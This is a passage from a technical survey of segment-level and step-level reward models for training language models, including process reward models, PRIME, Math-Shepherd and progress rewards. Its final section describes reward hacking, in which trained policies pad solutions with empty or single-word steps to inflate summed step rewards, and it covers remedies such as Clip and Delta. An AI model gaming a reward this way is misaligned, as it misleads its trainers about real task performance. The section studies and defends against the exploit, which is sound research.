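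Normalisation largely solves this. PPO implementations commonly subtract the mean of the reward model's scores and divide by their standard deviation. Subtracting a constant can't change the best policy when each response gets one score, but when each segment gets a score, the constant is subtracted once per segment, which removes the arbitrary 10.

A single mean causes trouble of its own, because scores vary with position. Responses often open with greetings and similar phrases, which contribute little and score low. Subtracting the overall mean makes their rewards strongly negative, and training produces what Yin and colleagues call an "impolite LM". They instead fit the mean and standard deviation as functions of a segment's relative position $p = j/J$, using 60,000 samples from the comparison data:

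$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma.$$

Each score becomes $(r - \text{Mean}(p))/\text{Std}(p)$. In the padding example, if the average score is 1 at every position, all three segments now get 0, so padding no longer increases the total reward. Segments that score above average for their position still get a positive reward, so the policy can increase its total reward by writing more of them.

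Dividing by a position-dependent standard deviation means that moving credit from one segment to another changes the total reward. Sets A and B can then lead to different best policies, so the ambiguity in the learned scores is no longer harmless. Yin and colleagues do not discuss this side effect.

The last step divides each segment's reward equally among its tokens. This keeps the total the same but has the same defect as uniform smoothing, on a smaller scale. If the wrong year is the last token of a ten-token segment, an algorithm that counts only current and later rewards assigns that token only a tenth of the segment's penalty.

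The table shows the results of replacing these steps one at a time, as tested by Yin and colleagues. The policy was Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), which scored 18.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 25.1 on Arena-Hard before training. Only the AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for length.

| Variant | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Characters per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31.1 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
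| No normalisation | 19.6 | 29.9 | 2,446 |
| One mean for all segments | 17.3 | 31.3 | 2,420 |
| Mean of final segments only | 20.3 | 29.2 | 2,551 |
| Whole reward on the segment's last token | 26.0 | 39.1 | 2,666 |
| Whole reward repeated on every token | 26.3 | 23.0 | 1,795 |

Without position-dependent normalisation, almost all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 disappeared. The evidence for splitting a segment's reward equally among its tokens is weaker. Putting the reward on the last token produced longer answers and a worse AlpacaEval 2 result, but the best Arena-Hard result by five points. Repeating the reward on every token counts a ten-token segment's reward ten times, so that variant also has a different objective.

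### Tokens, segments and whole responses

Yin and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each choice of unit. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 result, then the Arena-Hard result.

| Scored unit | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1 / 31.3 | 19.4 / 19.5 | 21.2 / 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.6 / 32.8 | – | – |
| Segment | 31.1 / 34.0 | 26.2 / 28.5 | 25.1 / 30.4 |
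| Token | 27.8 / 27.2 | 22.5 / 23.2 | 23.8 / 26.0 |

Segments scored highest in all six comparisons, beating tokens by 1 to 7 points. The results have no error bars, but their consistency across three starting models is encouraging. Normalisation made a larger difference, 11 to 14 points on AlpacaEval 2, so a segment reward model with poor normalisation could easily do worse than an ordinary one.

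Two hybrids help show where the gain came from. In one, the segment model supplied only its average score, at the end of the response. The policy reached 27.2 and 30.9, about the same as with an ordinary reward model, so learning segment scores had not made the model better at scoring whole responses. The gain came either from giving the scores during the response or from replacing the average with a normalised sum, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

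The other hybrid used an ordinary reward model to score the segments. Its results fell to 14.4 and 11.1, below those of the untrained policy. Near-random scores for partial responses would explain the drop. Yin and colleagues also appear to have rewarded each segment with the running score rather than the change in it, in which case a weak opening would lower the reward for every later segment.

Performance was much better with entropy cutoffs between 1.75 and 2.25, where segments averaged 10 to 22 tokens, than with a cutoff of 1.5, which makes shorter segments, so the method tolerates a fair range of lengths. The location of the cuts may matter too. The "sentence" version also split at commas and colons, so its segments may not have been much longer, yet it did worse on AlpacaEval 2 and wrote the longest answers. In a response about earthquakes that repeated sentences, the segment model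 gave the repetitions consistently low scores, while the token model still gave parts of them high scores.

### Segments that decide which tokens train

Dividing a response into segments can separate words that make sense only together. *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect". The sentence is true, but a reward model that scores the first clause alone will penalize it. The paper's method starts from token rewards and begins a new segment where the reward changes sharply. A neutral zone around the threshold keeps small fluctuations from creating new segments.

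Li and colleagues express the choice of segments as a trade-off. Let $u_t$ be a token's true reward, $\bar u_j$ the reward of its segment $a_j$, and $\eta$ the noise in each segment's score. The error for $J$ segments is then

$$\eta J + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\,\sum_{t \in a_j}\big(u_t - \bar u_j\big)^2.$$

If four tokens have true rewards 1, 1, −1 and −1, one segment with their average reward, 0, has an error of $4 + \eta$. Splitting the tokens in the middle into two segments gives $2\eta$, and using four single-token segments gives $4\eta$, so two segments are best if $\eta$ is below 4. Cutting after the first token instead gives about $2.7 + 2\eta$. In this example, moving the cut by one token can add more error than choosing the wrong number of segments.

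The method then trains only on tokens whose reward is above a baseline in preferred responses, and at or below it in rejected ones. A wrong year in a good answer is therefore neither reinforced nor penalized. Selecting tokens this way raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's average over 12 benchmarks from 79.2% to 80.4% with PPO and from 80.3% to 81.1% with DPO. The starting model scored 79.5%, so ordinary PPO had made it slightly worse.

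These results say little about learning from whole-response preferences, because the reward model had seen labelled reasoning steps and sentence-level ratings.

### Groups of tokens as single decisions

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reward model and its single score but changes what PPO treats as an action. It groups neighbouring tokens, five at a time by default, into macro actions. The value of a macro action is the average of the critic's values for its tokens. Generalized advantage estimation runs over macro actions, and all tokens in a macro action receive the same advantage. The policy still generates one token at a time.

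| Method | Reward | Unit of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | New score for each segment | Token |
| Li and colleagues | Token scores select which tokens train | Token |
| Chai and colleagues | Unchanged single score | Group of tokens |

Yin and colleagues describe their segments as actions too, but they feed each token's share of the reward into standard PPO, which still estimates an advantage for each token. *ARCA* (2026) likewise classes MA-RLHF among methods that change the unit of optimisation instead of the reward. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) uses whole reasoning steps as the unit. *SHARPO* (2026) assigns credit to segments of an agent's work using task success and hindsight feedback instead of preferences.

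Grouping tokens into segments doesn't change the objective. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about an agent's turns. Turn-level and token-level decisions have the same total return if the rewards and stopping rules match and there is no discount. But grouping does let more of the final score reach early decisions. With a critic that always predicts zero and $\lambda = 0.95$, the first of 500 tokens receives almost none of the score. Grouping the tokens in fives leaves 100 decisions, and the first receives about 0.6%.

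A larger $\lambda$ would have much the same effect as grouping tokens. Over five tokens, $\lambda = 0.99$ shrinks the signal about as much as 0.95 does over one group. Chai and colleagues used 0.95 for both methods, so ordinary PPO might have achieved some of their gain with a larger $\lambda$.

The gain was large on Reddit summaries. With grouping, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model took about 1,700 updates to match the reward that ordinary PPO reached after 3,700. Its final score was 1.41, compared with 0.84 for ordinary PPO. Human judges preferred its summaries 74% of the time, but its dialogue responses only 52% of the time. Each percentage comes from 50 prompts, so the dialogue result is compatible with no difference. For the 7-billion-parameter summarizer, Chai and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.01 to stabilise the grouped run. If ordinary PPO kept the higher value,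 the weaker penalty explains part of that model's gain.

Treating the entire summary as one action gave the highest reward, although GPT-4 gave higher ratings to groups of five tokens. The higher reward evidently didn't come from finer credit. The groups also didn't have to be meaningful phrases. On summaries, arbitrary blocks of five tokens scored 1.40, phrases from a grammatical parser 1.37, and groups based on the reference model's perplexity 1.27, all well above ordinary PPO. On dialogue, the parser's phrases did slightly better than the blocks (1.64 against 1.55). A badly placed boundary does less damage here than in a segment reward model, because it only makes neighbouring tokens share an advantage and doesn't change what the reward model has to learn.

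## How are step rewards used to train reasoning models?

Reasoning steps are easier to test than phrases in a chat answer, for which there is usually no independent way to tell whether a reward model's scores are correct. Suppose a problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. A solution calls the numerator $x$, writes $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$, and later reaches $5x = 6x - 14$. Anyone who knows algebra can check that line against the earlier ones. A trainer can also test it without doing any algebra, by having a language model finish the solution from that line many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer, 14.

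A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, where a step is usually one line of text. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the answer is correct.

### Selecting answers and training a policy

Many of the best-known results for PRMs come from best-of-$N$ selection, which uses no reinforcement learning and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates $N$ solutions to a problem, the PRM scores the steps in each, and the solution with the best combined score becomes the answer.

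In training, the PRM's step scores become rewards, and the policy changes in response to them. This is a harder use of a PRM than ranking solutions from a fixed policy, because training moves the policy towards whatever the PRM overrates. Training also depends on how the reward is divided between steps, whereas ranking requires only one score per solution.

### Labels from people

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 competition-style maths problems. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards its method. Most of the solutions they labeled had a wrong final answer but a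 high score from the current PRM, because such a solution must contain at least one step that the PRM had misjudged.

For most of the data, labelers stopped at the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a reason for this convention: once a solution contains an error, it is no longer clear what it means for a later step to be correct. Training then amounts to predicting where the first error occurs. If the PRM gives step $k$ a probability $c_k$ of being correct, the probability that step $j$ is the first error is

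$$(1-c_j)\prod_{k<j} c_k.$$

If a PRM gives three steps probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 of being correct, then by its estimates the chance that the first mistake is in the third step is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities of all its steps.

The best process reward model (PRM) in "Let's Verify Step by Step" solved 78.2% of 500 test problems by choosing among 1,860 solutions to each. On newer questions from science and maths exams, it got 72.9% right by choosing among 100 solutions to each. A reward model trained only on final answers got 63.8% on the same questions, and taking the most common answer got 61.3%.

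Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. This held even when the large PRM also supplied the outcome labels, and so could reject a solution that reached the correct answer by faulty reasoning. Step labels therefore helped by locating the error, as well as by catching correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues explain this by credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so a model learns little from a label that only marks another solution as wrong.

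They did not train the policy with these scores, so none of this shows that step rewards improve reinforcement learning.

### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, and they describe the mistakes of the model that wrote the solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labelers with sampling. A language model, the completer, finishes the solution $N$ times from the end of step $k$, and a program compares each final answer $a_j$ with the correct answer $a^*$. The step's estimated chance of success is

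$$\hat p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

The soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 2 of 8 continuations succeed when the solution contains only the definition of $x$, and 6 of 8 succeed after the equation $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ is added. In the table, the solution continues with a redundant line and then a mistake.

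| Latest step | Successes | Soft label | Hard label | Change in soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let $x$ be the numerator | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | – |
| $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.50 |
| So the fraction equals 2/5 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| $5x = 6x - 7$ | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | −0.625 |

The hard label captures none of this, because one continuation happened to correct the mistake and reach the right answer. The soft labels are informative but noisy. With 8 continuations, the estimates of 0.25 and 0.75 each have a standard error of about 0.15, so the measured gain of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.22. A PRM trained on many such labels averages out some of the noise.

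Zhang proves that if two sets of continuations start from the same state and follow the same rules, the average difference in their results is an unbiased estimate of the effect of replacing one step with another. The estimate holds only for the chosen completer, since using a stronger or weaker one would measure a different quantity. Zhang treats a PRM's predictions as a proxy for this effect unless someone has calibrated them against actual continuations.

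Wang, Li and colleagues checked their labels against 160 steps they had marked by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were right 86% of the time with 4 continuations, but became less accurate with more, because extra attempts give a bad step more chances to succeed by luck. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as continuations were added. PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well at selection, so the researchers used hard labels, which were simpler to train on.

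They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using the PRM's score as the reward at the end of every step. The comparison run used one score per solution from a learned outcome model. The figures are the percentages of problems solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a harder set.

| Policy and test | Before PPO | Outcome score | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
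| LLaMA 2, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step scores gave better results in all four comparisons, but by only 0.8 to 2.4 points, and the table has no error bars. Wang, Li and colleagues also conclude that the original reward model was not good enough to supervise the improved policy. Before PPO, using the PRM to select among Mistral's solutions to MATH problems was more accurate than a majority vote (37.3% against 35.1%). After PPO, the majority vote was more accurate (42.3% against 41.1%).

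### Correctness and progress

A step can be correct without helping. The redundant line in the table is true, but the chance of success is the same before and after it. Lightman and colleagues ran into this problem early on, when they built solutions one labelled step at a time. Some solutions got stuck in seemingly endless sequences of neutral steps, which were reasonable but hardly moved towards an answer.

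The usual definition of correctness permits redundant steps, such as restating the question. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work had never formally defined a correct step, and counts a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. Since a correct solution can restate the question repeatedly, each restatement counts as correct.

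Redundant steps do little harm when step rewards are used to select solutions, and Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive. But a policy trained on the soft labels in the table would earn 0.75 for the equation and another 0.75 for repeating part of the question. If the reward is instead the change in the label, the equation earns 0.50 and the repetition earns nothing. Over a whole solution, these changes add up to the final label minus the starting value, so extra steps can't accumulate reward.

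Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that an incorrect step may still make progress by ruling out an approach. For example, a solver who tries a substitution, sees it fail and drops it may be closer to the answer than before.

### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define a step's reward as its effect on another model's chance of success. They call this model the prover, $\mu$. If $V^\mu(s_k)$ is the prover's chance of finishing correctly from the text before step $k$, the step's progress is

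$$A^\mu(s_k, a_k) = V^\mu(s_{k+1}) - V^\mu(s_k).$$

In the example, writing the equation has a progress of 0.50 if the prover produced the continuations. Training adds this to the outcome reward, so the multiplier on step $k$ in the policy gradient is

$$Q^\pi(s_k, a_k) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s_k, a_k),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the policy's own chance of success after the step and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

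If the policy is its own prover, the second term adds no information. Subtracting a baseline turns $Q^\pi$ into $A^\pi$, so the multiplier is $(1+\alpha)A^\pi$. The update is larger than with the outcome reward alone but points in the same direction.

A prover that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds is no use either, because no step changes its chance of success much. Setlur and colleagues illustrate the choice of prover with a best-of-$K$ prover, which makes $K$ attempts and succeeds if any of them does. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. The table shows how much progress it would assign to two steps.

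| Policy's chance before and after the step | $K=1$ | $K=4$ | $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 25% to 75% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.0001 |

A stronger prover makes a small improvement easier to detect on a hard problem but hides a large improvement on an easier one, because the prover's 32 attempts would have succeeded without it. Setlur and colleagues prove that a policy's guaranteed improvement grows with the variation in the prover's progress scores across the steps the policy might take. The guarantee weakens when the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite orders.

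Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, as measured by the prover. If they also credited it with all later progress, the prover's values would act only as a baseline and drop out of the expected gradient. Their choice gives the prover some influence but loses the guarantee of potential-based shaping. If the policy has a 60% chance of success after one step and 50% after another, while the prover's progress is −0.1 for the first and +0.1 for the second, training with $\alpha = 1$ favors the second. The prover's progress values therefore have to match reasonably well which steps suit the policy.

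A trained model called a process advantage verifier predicts the progress, so the prover doesn't have to continue every solution during reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues tested it on MATH with Gemma policies of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Progress rewards raised accuracy by 11 points for the smaller policy and 15 for the larger, both over 7 points more than outcome rewards alone. They also matched the outcome-trained policies' accuracy in about a sixth as many training iterations, though this comparison leaves out the continuations needed to train the verifier.

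The best prover for both policies was the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model. Both policies surpassed it within a few updates, so the 9-billion-parameter policy could not have been copying a better problem solver. Progress rewards also preserved more variety. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the small policy trained with progress rewards solved over 7 percentage points more problems than the outcome-trained one. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained policy solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned model did before reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, since a useful first step earns reward even in a solution that later fails.

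### Step scores from final answers alone

Sampled labels need many continuations. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 extra generations, whereas an outcome label requires one comparison with the answer key. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores from outcome labels by changing how the outcome model computes its score. As in DPO, the score is a scaled log-ratio of two language models' probabilities:

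$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Training raises $r_\phi(y)$ for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. The loss can compare pairs of solutions, as in DPO, or be a cross-entropy that treats $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$ as the probability that a single solution is correct. After training, a step's reward is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

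Let $q_t$ be the sum of these log-ratios up to token $t$. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta} \,\Big|\, y_{1:t}\Big],$$

where the expectation covers all the ways in which the reference model might finish the solution. With a very large $\beta$, this is the average final score, like *Math-Shepherd*'s soft label. With a very small one it is the highest final score, like the hard label. The equation holds for any two language models, even before training. It shows that the partial scores agree with the model's own final scores, but those final scores may themselves be wrong.

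Yuan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, which is close to the hard end. If every correct solution has the same high score and every wrong one a much lower score, increasing the success rate from 2 in 8 to 6 in 8 raises $q_t$ by only $\beta \log 3$, or about 0.055. A step that makes success impossible lowers $q_t$ by almost the entire gap between the two scores. Such rewards should therefore identify fatal errors much more clearly than helpful steps.

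The experiments tested only the selection of solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, then used it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions generated by three other models. The table shows average accuracy on MATH problems.

| Method of selection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1's own probabilities, no further training | 45.8 |
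| PRM with *Math-Shepherd*-style labels | 47.8 |
| Log-ratio model, cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| Log-ratio model, DPO | 50.4 |

The model in the second row serves as a control. It never saw the outcome labels, yet it achieved more than half of the improvement. Still, both log-ratio models beat the PRM with sampled step labels, and the cross-entropy version needed about 39 times less compute for data and training. Adding the sampled step labels to the DPO version didn't help, though Yuan and colleagues caution that those labels were noisy and that there might be a better way to use them.

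### PRIME: updating the reward model during training

Cui and colleagues used this model to provide rewards for reinforcement learning in a method called PRIME. The policy and the reward model both start as copies of the supervised fine-tuned model, so every token reward is zero at first. The policy generates four responses to each problem, and a program grades the final answers or, for code, runs tests. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy, computes the token rewards, and then trains the reward model on the same graded responses with cross-entropy. The reward model needs no labels beyond those already used for outcome training.

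PRIME calculates the two returns separately and adds them. For token $t$ of response $i$, without a discount, the advantage is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{u=t}^{T_i}\big(r_\phi(y_u^i) - b_i\big) + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_o(y^j).$$

Here $r_o$ is the outcome reward, $K$ is the number of responses, and $b_i$ is the average token reward in the other responses. The method works on tokens, so it doesn't require deciding where each step begins.

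PRIME's main experiment started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after fine-tuning on 230,000 examples. The baseline used the same outcome reward and the same comparison between responses, but no token rewards. After 240 steps, average accuracy on seven maths and coding tests had risen from 28.8% to 36.9% with the baseline and to 41.0% with PRIME. PRIME reached the baseline's final training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 28% longer (680 seconds against 531), so PRIME needed about half the time. Its average accuracy reached 43.9% after 592 steps.

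PRIME added 1.7 points to GRPO, 1.8 to REINFORCE and 3.6 to PPO. The size of the reward model made little difference. Policies with 7 billion parameters scored within a point of one another whether the reward model had 3, 7 or 14 billion.

#### A frozen and an updated reward model

To test whether the updates matter, Cui and colleagues first trained a separate reward model on 500,000 additional solutions by other models. In one run they froze it, and in another they kept updating it on the policy's own solutions. The frozen model distinguished correct from incorrect solutions well at first, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed. The updated model became more accurate, and the policy trained with it did better on the tests.

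The PRM that started with no special training performed best once it was updated. Cui and colleagues suggest that it suited the policy better because it was trained only on the policy's own outputs. The comparison supports updating the PRM and also shows that a good initial PRM is not essential, at least where a program can grade every answer.

#### What the token rewards add

Cui and colleagues describe their token rewards as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. But the potential, $q_t$, is not zero when a response ends, and PRIME never subtracts this final value. Each response's total reward therefore includes the reward model's score for the whole response as well as the outcome reward. The baseline $b_i$ also changes the objective, because PRIME subtracts it once per token and its effect on the total grows with response length, as with the normalised segment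 rewards.

One of their own experiments helps to separate these effects. They used the log-ratio model in two ways with REINFORCE, leaving out $b_i$.

| Use of the log-ratio model | Multiplier on token $t$ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | $r_o(y)$ | 36.0 |
| As a value estimate | $r_o(y) - q_{t-1}$ | 36.6 |
| As token rewards | $r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}$ | 37.8 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the model works better as a reward than as a value. The middle row is exactly what correct potential-based shaping would give, with the potential subtracted at the end. The last row differs from it only by $r_\phi(y)$, which is the same for every token in a response, so the extra 1.2 points can't come from finer credit assignment. A learned score may help because it can rank two wrong solutions that the answer check treats alike. This explanation is tentative because the differences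 are small and they report no repeated runs.

Zhong and colleagues found that shaping alone gave nearly all of RTO's benefit with $\lambda = 0.95$. The experiment in the table instead uses full returns ($\lambda = 1$), so a potential acts only as a baseline and can't shorten the delay before a reward arrives.

### Checkers that reason about each step

PRIME and *Math-Shepherd* both need an answer key. A capable language model can instead read a solution and judge its steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained such a checker without human labels or correct answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. A 14-billion-parameter model then learned from the checks that matched the vote.

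Voting made the labels more accurate. On 788 steps that the researchers had labeled themselves, the majority vote agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. The resulting PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 66.4 of a PRM trained on labels from a verifier with access to the correct answers. Rahman and colleagues explain that this access biased the verifier, which tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't.

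They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The main reward was the checker's verdict on the whole solution, which it gave after writing a reason and a verdict for each step. The model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six maths tests, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from the answer key. The result shows that examining the steps can produce a better overall verdict, but it doesn't test dense rewards, because every token in a solution received the same advantage.

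A set of controls on three of the tests is more informative.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 29.7 |
| Checker, final verdict only | 33.5 |
| Checker, step verdicts without reasons | 34.0 |
| Answer key | 38.0 |
| Checker, step verdicts with reasons | 41.1 |
| The same checker, with credit by step | 44.0 |

The coin-flip reward did not change accuracy, so not just any reward would have helped. Writing reasons appears to matter more than only labelling steps. But the main results table gives different scores for the same tests, averaging 42.1% without reasons and 45.1% with them, so the benefit of writing reasons may be closer to 3 points than 7.

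The last row does use step-level credit. Rahman and colleagues call the method Selective Advantage. It starts from the solution's advantage $A$ and gives the tokens in step $k$

$$A_k = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } A \geq 0 \text{ and the step is correct, or } A < 0 \text{ and it is incorrect,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Step rewards avoid reinforcing errors in successful solutions or penalizing correct steps in failed ones. The last two rows use the same checker, so the 2.9-point gain is fairly direct evidence that finer credit helps. The gain is small for these tests, though, because two of the three are AIME papers with 30 problems each, and one extra correct answer on either raises the average by 1.1 points.

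Other ways of using the step verdicts helped less. Blending them into GRPO's advantage gave 41.2%, no better than the uniform version. Adding the fraction of correct steps to each solution's reward gave the worst result of the four formulas, partly because the policy could raise that fraction by splitting easy work into more steps. The comparison with the answer key is also limited because the checker learned from a model much larger than the policy and may have passed on some of that model's knowledge to the policy.

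In *ExpRL* (2026), a verifier compares the policy's attempt with a complete reference solution, not just its final answer, and gives partial credit even when the attempt's final answer is wrong. This matters most on hard problems, where every sampled attempt may fail and so earn an outcome reward of zero. One version scores only the complete attempt, while another also scores partial attempts to locate the credit within the full attempt. The method prepares a model for later reinforcement learning by widening the range of solutions it can produce.

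Many proofs have no final answer to check, so sampling continuations doesn't work for them unless something can judge the finished proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels on Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every inference, and uses those labels to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

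## How do policies exploit intermediate rewards?

Suppose a process reward model (PRM) scores the three steps of a correct solution 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and training adds the scores for a total reward of 2.2. If the policy adds an empty step, such as "Let us continue", and that step also scores 0.9, the total rises to 3.1 although the solution is no better. This is reward exploitation, or reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without doing better at what the trainers wanted to measure.

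This exploit comes from the scoring rule, the formula that turns step scores into rewards. The empty step contains no error, so 0.9 may be a fair estimate of its correctness, but summing the scores still rewards the policy for it. Other exploits come from the judge, the model that produces the scores, when it gives bad work a high score. The distinction matters because a more accurate judge won't stop a policy from exploiting the formula.

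### Adding steps and leaving them out

The table shows the results of applying several rules to the solution, the same solution with the empty step, and a response consisting of one harmless remark, such as "This is an interesting problem", which scores 0.95.

| Rule | Solution | Solution plus empty step | Remark only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
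| Sum, after subtracting 1 from each score | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.05 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Sum of changes in score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Sum of changes, with the last score subtracted at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When every step reward is positive, each extra step raises the total, so the policy gains by writing more. If every reward is negative instead, the policy gains by stopping early, because each extra step lowers the total. Subtracting 1 from every score is enough to change the incentive from writing more to stopping early.

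Rewarding only the minimum score, or only the changes in score, removes the gain from the empty step. But both rules rank the remark above the solution, because a response that attempts nothing contains no weak step. The last row is potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged and would have stopped the bicycle agent from gaining reward by riding in circles. It gives every response the same total, so only the outcome reward determines which response is best. Under the other rules, a large enough outcome reward can still rank the solution first. If a correct answer adds 1, the minimum rule gives the solution 1.6 and leaves the remark at 0.95.

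### Padding

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed padding in practice. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO on maths problems. One run rewarded only correct final answers, and another added a PRM's score at the end of every step. The PRM was trained on hard labels like *Math-Shepherd*'s, with eight continuations per step.

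With the added step scores, solutions grew longer and split into many short steps, and eventually some steps were a single word or an emoji. In one solution to a problem about finding the tenth term of a sequence, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Much later, the policy wrote "Step ready" and "Step nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The whole solution's return was 146.42, although no step can score more than 1.

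In this example, the PRM gave the filler low scores, although Gao and colleagues conclude that it can't recognise meaningless repetition as poor. The scores were still positive, and because they are summed, every extra step with a positive score raises the total reward. A more accurate PRM would have slowed the padding but not removed the incentive to pad.

They also tested common remedies on artificial solutions. Starting from a correct solution, they added nonsense steps to the end, repeated a middle step or repeated the last sentence, then compared the return with the original's. A penalty for each step still favoured the padded versions. Dividing by the number of steps failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough. An average can fail because a new step that scores above the average raises it, as the table above shows. With a fixed penalty of 0.8 per step, the empty step still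 adds 0.1 to the return, while the useful steps that scored 0.6 and 0.7 reduce it.

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $c_k$ and sets any positive result to zero:

$$r_k = \min(c_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

With $\eta = 0.8$, the three steps of the solution get −0.2, −0.1 and 0, and the empty step gets 0, so padding no longer increases the total reward. Every step reward is now zero or negative, so the policy could also gain by leaving out doubtful steps, but the reward for a correct answer discourages this.

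The second remedy, Delta, subtracts the next step's score. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} c_k - c_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1, \\ c_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1, \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

This reward subtracts the next step's score from the current one, whereas the usual change in score subtracts the previous step's. Adding the rewards from step $k$ onwards cancels all the later scores and leaves $c_k$. Each step before the last therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps. The PRM contributes only the first step's score to a solution's total, so its contribution can't grow with length.

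Delta still leaves a small incentive to pad responses with empty steps. The last step gets no credit from the PRM, while an empty step before it gets credit for its own score. If the policy could finish now or add a filler step and reach the same answer, an algorithm that credits each step with the rewards from that step onward will favor a filler step scored 0.9 over a final step that gets 0. This changes the update even though the response's total reward stays the same. Applying Clip first removes the incentive, because a filler step can then get at most zero.

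The table shows the percentage of MATH test problems solved. Greedy decoding always picks the model's most probable token, while sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Plus step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Plus normalised step scores, after two passes | 29.7 | 27.1 |
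| Plus normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Plus Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
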